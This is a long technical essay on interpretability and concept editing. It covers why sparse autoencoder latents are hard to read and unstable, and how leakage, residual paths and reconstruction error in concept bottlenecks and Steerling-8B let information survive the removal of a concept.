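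A small example shows why an autoencoder's latents can be hard to read. The seven days of the week are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday in the east and going anticlockwise. Activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder could rebuild every point from four latents, one for each compass direction.

| Day | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
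| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Saturday | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

The north latent is most active for Wednesday, so a person would probably name it "Wednesday". But removing it would also affect Tuesday, leaving it with only 0.62 in the east, which is Monday's direction but weaker. Wednesday would keep only 0.22 in the west, a faint signal pointing midway between Thursday and Friday. The west latent is active from Wednesday to Saturday, a range of days that has no name. The ring is easy to understand only when someone looks at all four latents together.

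Bhalla and colleagues say that a small, fixed group S of latents captures a manifold if it rebuilds every point x on it to within a small error ε:

‖x − Σ hⱼ(x)dⱼ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents j in S.

The four compass latents do this exactly. An autoencoder can also tile a manifold, with each latent covering only a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two approaches, with many redundant latents active at each point. They group latents that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely. This method could also find siblings from a split, which are never active together.

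Tiling may use up latents that other features need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that dozens of ever narrower latents kept reducing the training error slightly. To see what this could do in a large dictionary, they assumed that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the error on a feature to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that N latents find grows only as

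N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents capture only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, where a single common feature was a manifold, 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models. With artificial shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents stopped helping the autoencoders early on.

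Even for an ordinary object, the set of active latents depends on how the object is described. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that putting one to five adjectives in front of a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. For example, some of the latents that are active on "shovel" alone may be inactive on "shovel" in "yellow shovel".

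The model may have lost less information about the noun than this suggests, because the researchers counted only whether a latent was on or off, so one that had barely been active counted as much as a strong one. Many of the lost latents had also been detectable in earlier layers. Absorption may explain some of the losses, but they were similar in Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption. The latents an editor finds with the word "shovel" alone may not be the ones that matter in a longer description.

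### Accidents of one training run

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights produce a different dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a latent with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did.

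A language model explained the latents and tested its explanations on new passages. The share of latents whose explanations scored perfectly was about 4.5 times larger among the stable latents than among the others. No people took part, so the figure doesn't show how much easier the stable latents are for a person to read.

Many unstable latents were easy to describe, for instance as responding to "Tro" at the start of a word. Among explanations that predicted activations reasonably well, 38.9% of those for unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% of those for stable latents. Switching off unstable latents changed GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

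Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs covered much the same region of the activations, although their individual directions differed. This can happen with the ring of days, which four latents at other angles would rebuild just as well. In an artificial dataset, 20 of 100 features shared a two-dimensional space. Their directions reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, while those of the other 80 reappeared almost every time.

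The protein model gives a reason not to dismiss every unstable latent as an accident. Biological annotations supported the kinase latent and all four zinc latents, yet all five were unstable across three training runs. Jedryszek and Crook found no evidence that these latents belonged to a group that covered the same region in each run. Perhaps an autoencoder with a limited dictionary finds such rare patterns in only some runs.

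Stability is still a useful check on explanation scores, which can be high even when the network has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, some latents had high scores but very few were stable.

### Faults of the tool or distinctions people lack

Some researchers blame unreadable latents on the extraction tool. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many reported failures of sparse autoencoders come from interpreting single directions when the network's features are curved. The results on stability also support this side, because the tool's design affects them even when the network stays the same. On one layer of GPT-2, the share of unstable latents ranged from 0.3% to 11.8%, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many latents it used at once. (The design with the fewest unstable latents also rebuilt the activations less accurately.)

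Others think that networks use distinctions that people lack, so even a perfect tool would find features that people can't read. Bolik and colleagues provide some support for this view. People judge some members of a category to be more typical than others, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Bolik and colleagues tested whether a model's representations of more typical members were also more similar to its representation of the category. Similarity between the sets of active autoencoder latents was practically unrelated to people's judgements. Similarity between the model's original activations also matched those judgements poorly, so the autoencoder can't be the only cause.

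The best-known evidence for this view comes from images and involves no extraction tool. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues studied patterns that help to classify photographs but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

and it is non-robust if the worst small change δ to each image makes it misleading on average:

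E[min y · f(x + δ)] < 0, with the minimum over all small changes δ.

The researchers made slight changes to pictures. For example, they altered a picture of a dog so that a network classified it as a cat, though people still saw a dog. They then labelled the picture "cat". A new network trained only on such pictures classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, although the training labels looked wrong to people. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

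Later work narrowed this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran produced alterations that same year that fool a network but teach a new one nothing useful, so some alterations work by exploiting errors in the network. Gabriel Goh found that features visible to people could account for part of the result in one version of the experiment. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues reported that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained by methods other than ordinary classification, so these features may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

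These replies weaken the claim that non-robust features are concepts in any deep sense. But a feature can still be unreadable even when the tool works correctly, because a network can rely on a pattern that predicts the right answer and that people don't notice. People can reduce this reliance without reading the pattern by training the network on altered images with their correct labels, although this usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs.

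The AlphaZero concepts mentioned earlier are a different test because the program learned chess by playing against itself, not from human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that these concepts appear to go beyond what chess players knew. It also reports that the four grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrate the concepts, so in this case people could learn a distinction they had lacked.

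The four players who learned concepts from AlphaZero are among the best in the world, so their success is weak evidence that non-experts could do the same. It also doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people would fail to grasp. Before editing a concept, someone would need to know every position in which it applies, which is harder than solving a set of positions.

Each side is therefore right about some features. A latent would be good evidence of a distinction people lack if it reappeared across training runs and autoencoder designs, if it affected the network's output, and if experts as well as lay people failed the intruder test on it. None of these studies combined all three checks.

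### Editing without understanding

The most cautious choice is to leave an unreadable latent alone. This does no new damage, but the network keeps using any misleading cue the latent represents. For example, someone who removes every gendered latent they recognise can't be sure that the ones they couldn't read are unrelated to gender.

They could instead switch the latent off temporarily and see what changes, in line with Ronge and colleagues' advice to judge latents by their effects. The risk is that the test inputs don't include the cases that matter. The kinase sequence occurs only 23 times among the 196,175 amino acids in the protein data, so a change that affected only those places would barely alter an average over all of them. (Jedryszek and Crook did not test whether the network uses this latent.)

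Permanently removing a latent carries the same risk and adds another. If the latent is one of several that represent a ring, removing it distorts the other values, as it did with Tuesday. If the latent is unstable and has little effect, removing it may do no harm but may also achieve nothing, because other latents can represent much of the same information.

Editing the whole group avoids some of these problems if the group is correct. Bhalla and colleagues caution that latents that respond to several things make such groups unreliable. Removing a group that is too large would also damage the unrelated features in it.

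Asking an expert, or looking for a better explanation, leaves the network unchanged but can lead people to see patterns that aren't there. One of the researchers who tested DECODE usually read the summary of the automatic explanations before the passages. For one latent, the summary was the word "missing". The researcher first rejected this explanation because few passages seemed to fit, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same researcher changed two other verdicts in this way. Kim and colleagues attribute all three changes to the influence of the summaries and recommend reading the passages first.

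A person can also replace the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. The new autoencoder rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary one, and its explanations scored slightly higher (0.850 compared with 0.818). But it did slightly worse on two tests of removing a concept by switching off latents (0.258 compared with 0.269, and 0.090 compared with 0.107).

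Selecting latents by stability can also discard rare patterns that are real. In the protein model, five of the latents that passed the intruder test responded to functional sites: three to zinc-binding sites, one to the kinase sequence and one to another kind of binding site. Jedryszek and Crook's stability cut-off would have kept only the last of these five.

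## Information that lies outside the editable categories

Some information a network uses is missing from the list of categories, or is in a category whose name doesn't indicate it. Someone can therefore remove the right category and find that the output still depends on the information they tried to remove. An unreadable latent doesn't present this problem in the same way, because it appears in the dictionary and a person can switch it off without understanding it.

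### Three routes around an edit

Suppose the waterbird classifier from the toy model relies on water in more ways than its categories show. Beak-or-wing now takes values between 0 and 1. The classifier also has a residual path, which uses the network's activations to add a number to the score without passing through any category. The table compares two photographs of the same bird, one on a lake and one on grass.

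| Part of the score | On a lake | On grass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × water-A | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 × water-B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 × beak-or-wing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Residual path | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Removing water-A reduces the difference between the photographs from 2.7 to 1.2. Although water-A is the right category to remove, 44% of the effect of water remains.

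The residual path accounts for 0.4 of what remains. The second predictor that Yuksekgonul and colleagues added to their bottlenecks is one such path. Another 0.3 comes from leakage, where a concept's exact value carries information beyond whether the named thing is present. The beak concept's values in the two photographs, 0.9 and 0.6, both mean that the beak is visible. The beak is the same in both, so the difference reflects only the water. The last 0.5 comes from water-B, a duplicate that the person overlooked.

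Later training can increase all of these. If it doubled the remaining contributions, the difference would be 2.4, almost as large as before the edit.

### The three parts of Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs, has a residual path by design. At each position in a text, the model computes a list of activations a(x). As Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, the model then divides this list into three parts:

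a(x) = known(x) + discovered(x) + residual(x)

The known part is a weighted sum over about 33,000 named concepts. To obtain them, the company had a language model tag millions of documents, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a second model to label the rest of the training text. With pᵢ(x) for the activation of concept i, which lies between 0 and 1, and dᵢ for its direction,

known(x) = p₁(x)d₁ + p₂(x)d₂ + …

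The discovered part has the same form, but its roughly 100,000 concepts have no labels during training. The residual is what remains after the other two parts.

The model's last step is linear. It scores each candidate word y by multiplying the activations by a fixed list of weights w_y, so concept i contributes exactly

pᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · w_y).

A concept with an activation of 0.8 whose direction gives 2.5 for the word "goal" adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the score of "goal". Nguyen (2026) claims in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that, because concepts add to scores in this way, people can add, remove and combine any concepts the model has learned without retraining it.

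The exact sum is weaker evidence than it seems. Guide Labs defines the residual as a(x) minus the other two parts, so the three would add up to a(x) even if the concepts had random directions. For the same reason, setting a concept to zero changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value. Recalculating the residual after the edit would add back exactly the amount removed.

Guide Labs therefore tries to keep the residual small. During training, it randomly drops the residual so that the model cannot depend on it, and it trains the discovered part to match whatever the named concepts leave over. It also penalizes linear overlap between the known and discovered parts.

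In support of this design, Guide Labs claims in its announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that over 84% of the contribution to the model's word scores comes from the concepts. The company also claims that running the model without the residual has only a small effect on several standard benchmarks.

The 84% does not mean that people can read or edit 84% of what determines the output. The company's technical report defines a measure of this kind, presumably the same one. With K, D and R for the contributions of the known part, the discovered part and the residual to a word's score,

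share from concepts = (|K| + |D|) / (|K| + |D| + |R|).

If K were 1.0, D 7.4 and R 1.6, the share would be 84%, but the named concepts would supply only 10%. A word's score also matters only relative to other words' scores. Suppose the concepts add 8.4 to both "he" and "she", while the residual adds 1.6 to "he" and 1.4 to "she". The share for "he" is 84%, but the difference between the two words' scores comes entirely from the residual.

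The benchmark result has a similar gap, because running the model without the residual still leaves the 100,000 discovered concepts in place. For someone who edits only named concepts, these act as a second residual. They can contain information that a named concept should cover. If the automatic labels don't mark a passage as being about a woman, for example, the training target for the discovered part includes any information about her gender in the activations.

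Guide Labs suppresses a concept by pushing the activations in several layers away from the concept's direction and lowering the scores of words that the direction promotes, rather than only setting the concept's activation to zero. Simply subtracting a concept's contribution raised the scores of unrelated words, such as "problem" and "breakpoints" for a concept about publishing, so the method only lowers scores. Suppressing a concept this way could keep its typical vocabulary out of the text while the information still affects other choices. For example, a model that avoids the word "she" could still describe women as nurses and men as surgeons.

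### Whether the named concepts carry the computation

A model trained to have concepts that look interpretable might compute its answers without using them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* invites readers to match concepts with the words they promote, and attributes the easy matches to training for interpretability. But a good match only shows what a concept would do if it were active, which doesn't establish how much the model relies on it.

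Guide Labs acknowledges this danger in its technical report, writing that a dominant residual would leave the sum exact but "practically vacuous". It also has a partial answer to the objection, because training does not directly link a concept's direction to particular words, so a match between the two does more than repeat the training labels.

In the company's study, human raters saw words characteristic of a concept and scored how well possible names fitted them. The company's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had suggested and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. This supports the names in the library, which existed before the model did, but the study did not test whether the model uses the concepts.

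Edits performed poorly in an independent test. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether Steerling-8B could recognise medical emergencies and other hazards in short descriptions of patients. In the 200 physician-written descriptions, the model detected 47 hazards and missed 85. For each type of hazard, the researchers selected the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed cases, then changed their values.

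| Edit | Missed hazards corrected, of 85 | Correct detections lost, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to their 95th percentile in detected cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

The edits changed many answers, so the concepts do affect the model's output. But editing the hazard concepts worked no better than editing random ones, and switching them off worked about as well as turning them up. If these concepts carried the model's information about hazards, these edits should have had different effects.

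The model may have had little such information to begin with. Across the study's 400 descriptions, it flagged 35.4% of the hazards and 30.5% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. This may be partly because Guide Labs initially released only a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The unedited answers also involved random sampling. If the edited ones did too, some answers would have changed without any edit. The researchers did not run the model without its residual, so we can't tell from their results whether the information took that route.

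A fairer test would use a task the model does well and compare the effect of a named concept with and without the residual and the discovered concepts.

### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

Named concepts can leak information even in a model without a residual path. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a concept named "young" whose value also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". Someone who removed every concept related to sport would miss this information. Training encourages leakage whenever the extra information improves predictions, and leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy.

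The same paper proposes a measure that compares predicted concept values with the true ones. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. It then trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer from the first n concepts, one using predicted values and the other using true values:

gap(n) = F1 from predicted values − F1 from true values

The true values of irrelevant concepts can't help much. If the predicted values of the same concepts do help, they must contain something else.

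To guard against leakage in Steerling-8B, Guide Labs replaces predicted concept values with the labelled ones during training, because the labelled values carry no hidden information. It does this in every step at first, then gradually less often. The precaution is only partial because the model uses its own predicted values in the remaining steps.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in models trained on artificial data, where every concept's true value was known. They calculated how much more information a predicted concept carried about the answer than its true value did. In a single training run, this excess averaged 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with more numbers and so has more room for extra information.

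The leakage measure can miss information that bypasses the concepts. One model in the comparison has almost no leakage, at 0.002, but until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

### When correct values make a model worse

Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark that uses drawings of fictional robots. A rule based on body parts determines which of two types each robot belongs to. The researchers could therefore leave out a relevant concept on purpose and see what happened when someone corrected the others.

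One set of concepts contained everything the rule depended on. With this set, an ordinary bottleneck classified 84.5% of the robots correctly. Its accuracy rose to 92.0% after the researchers corrected all the concept values. A network without concepts classified 88% correctly.

A second set of concepts imitated what annotators might list after seeing only some of the robots. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the training pictures showed only six of the ten kinds of foot, and the only feet the set named were those six. Correcting every concept value raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below that of the network without concepts. The corrected model was right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of the others, because no concept in the set could indicate whether an unfamiliar foot was pointy.

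Three other designs, which can pass on information beyond the listed concepts, did not solve the problem. In one of them, the concept embedding model, the embeddings recorded the shape of unfamiliar robot feet, but not in a form that a model trained on other feet could reliably use. A simple classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could identify the foot shape from the embeddings 99% of the time. When the classifier was trained on familiar feet instead, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones ranged from 30% to 90% across four runs.

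The most surprising result was that inserting the correct values lowered accuracy when a program had labelled or chosen the concepts. To find out why, the researchers also inserted the model's own answers, rounded to "present" or "absent". The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for ordinary bottlenecks on the robots whose concepts the researchers changed.

| Concepts | Model's own answers, rounded | Correct values |
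|---|---|---|
| Everything the rule depends on | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| The annotators' list | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

Rounding doesn't change whether the model considers a concept present, so in the last three rows rounding must have discarded something else the model was using. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage. Rounding also discards legitimate information about how confident the model was in each concept, but that loss can't explain why the correct values also did harm. Unusual combinations of extreme scores might also reduce accuracy, since the researchers replaced each score in these models with a very low or very high one.

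The effect was much larger on photographs of 25 bird species. A bottleneck with automatically labelled concepts was right 84.8% of the time, and correcting all of its concepts reduced this to 44.5%. With concepts labelled by people, the same correction raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run.

These experiments changed values on single inputs and left the categories unchanged. They still matter for editing categories, because a concept with leakage affects the output in ways its name doesn't suggest. Removing the concept also removes that hidden information.

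The gain from correcting concepts also depends on who corrects them. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the concepts, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model made most of its mistakes about the robots' knees, the concept that needed correction most often.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

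A sparse autoencoder has a residual of its own, because it rebuilds a model's activations only approximately:

a(x) = â(x) + error(x)

The sum of latents â(x) is the part that people can edit. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the rest, which they call dark matter. They wanted to know whether a fixed linear formula could calculate the error from the activations:

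error(x) ≈ B · a(x)

B is a table of weights, which the researchers fitted on 150,000 activations from a language model and tested on another 97,000. They repeated this for many autoencoders and three models. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A similar formula predicted the size of the error better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation.

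Random noise can't be predicted, so the fact that part of the error can be suggests that autoencoders consistently miss certain directions in the activations. A larger dictionary can learn some of these directions, and the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same as long as the number of active latents did. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones.

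Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its data unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. Autoencoders of this kind may therefore never turn some of the information outside the dictionary into latents that a person can edit.

Replacing a language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction makes the model predict text less well. Adding back either part of the reconstruction error improves the predictions, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

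An editor can remove a latent in two ways. The first is to subtract its contribution from the original activations, which keeps the autoencoder's error, including anything in it that relates to the removed concept. In the autoencoders that Engels and colleagues studied, the rebuilt activations were about 10% shorter than the originals. If a latent for gendered words rebuilds 0.9 of a unit in its direction, subtracting it leaves 0.1, and a later layer with large weights could still respond to that. Such shrinkage explains only part of the predictable error. The second way is to pass on only the remaining latents. This discards the trace of gender along with everything else in the error, so the model gets worse at unrelated tasks.

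### Checks after an edit

Overall accuracy is a poor check on the effects of removing a concept. In the robot benchmark, the researchers constrained a bottleneck's weight for knees, which reduced it to zero and removed the concept. Accuracy on the training data fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and the model did better than before on new robots because it had been bad at recognising knees. But correcting all the concepts now improved accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint. Anyone who planned to have experts correct the model would not have seen this loss by checking overall accuracy.

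A more informative test uses data in which relying on the removed concept would give the wrong answer. For the waterbird classifier, these could be photographs of ducks on grass and sparrows beside lakes. If accuracy still depends on the background, the edit has failed, however the information reached the output. For many concepts, people will have to collect or construct suitable photographs.

To find how information about a removed concept still reaches the output, an editor can run the model without its residual on pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept. If the outputs differ less than before, the residual was carrying some of that information. In Steerling-8B, the last step is linear, so the editor can directly calculate what the residual adds to each word without running the model again. To check for leakage, the editor can round the remaining concept values, as Skirzyński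 and colleagues did, and see whether the answers change.

Another check is to train a simple classifier to recover the removed concept from what is left. If it succeeds on new data, the information is still there, but this can happen without leakage because the concepts themselves are correlated. For example, when most waterbirds sit on water, the presence of a beak predicts water fairly well. A second classifier trained on the true values of the remaining concepts shows how much of the success to expect from such correlations.

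Information can also be present without being used. Basu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of another language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The best of them ranked a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time, although the model itself reported only 45% of the hazards. The researchers also found 3,695 autoencoder latents that were associated with hazards, and holding the top 20 at the level typical of detected cases changed none of the model's verdicts on hazards. (Their autoencoder used an average of 1,455 latents at once, so it was hardly sparse.)

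The 98.2% probably overstates how much information about hazards the model contained. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patient records. A classifier that detected only where a description came from would score about 83%. Someone who removes a concept and then tests for it with a classifier can be misled in the same way, because the classifier may detect something that merely accompanies the concept in the test data.

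Failing to recover information from the embeddings doesn't prove that it is absent, either. The classifier trained on familiar robot feet often misclassified the unfamiliar ones, although the embeddings contained information about their shape. The training examples for this check should therefore include the kinds of input the edit has to work on.

In the waterbird classifier, the two photographs still differ by 1.2 after the editor removes water-A. Dropping the residual reduces this to 0.8, and rounding beak-or-wing to 1 in both photographs reduces it to 0.5. The rest must come from a category on the list, and the editor identifies water-B by comparing the remaining contributions one by one.
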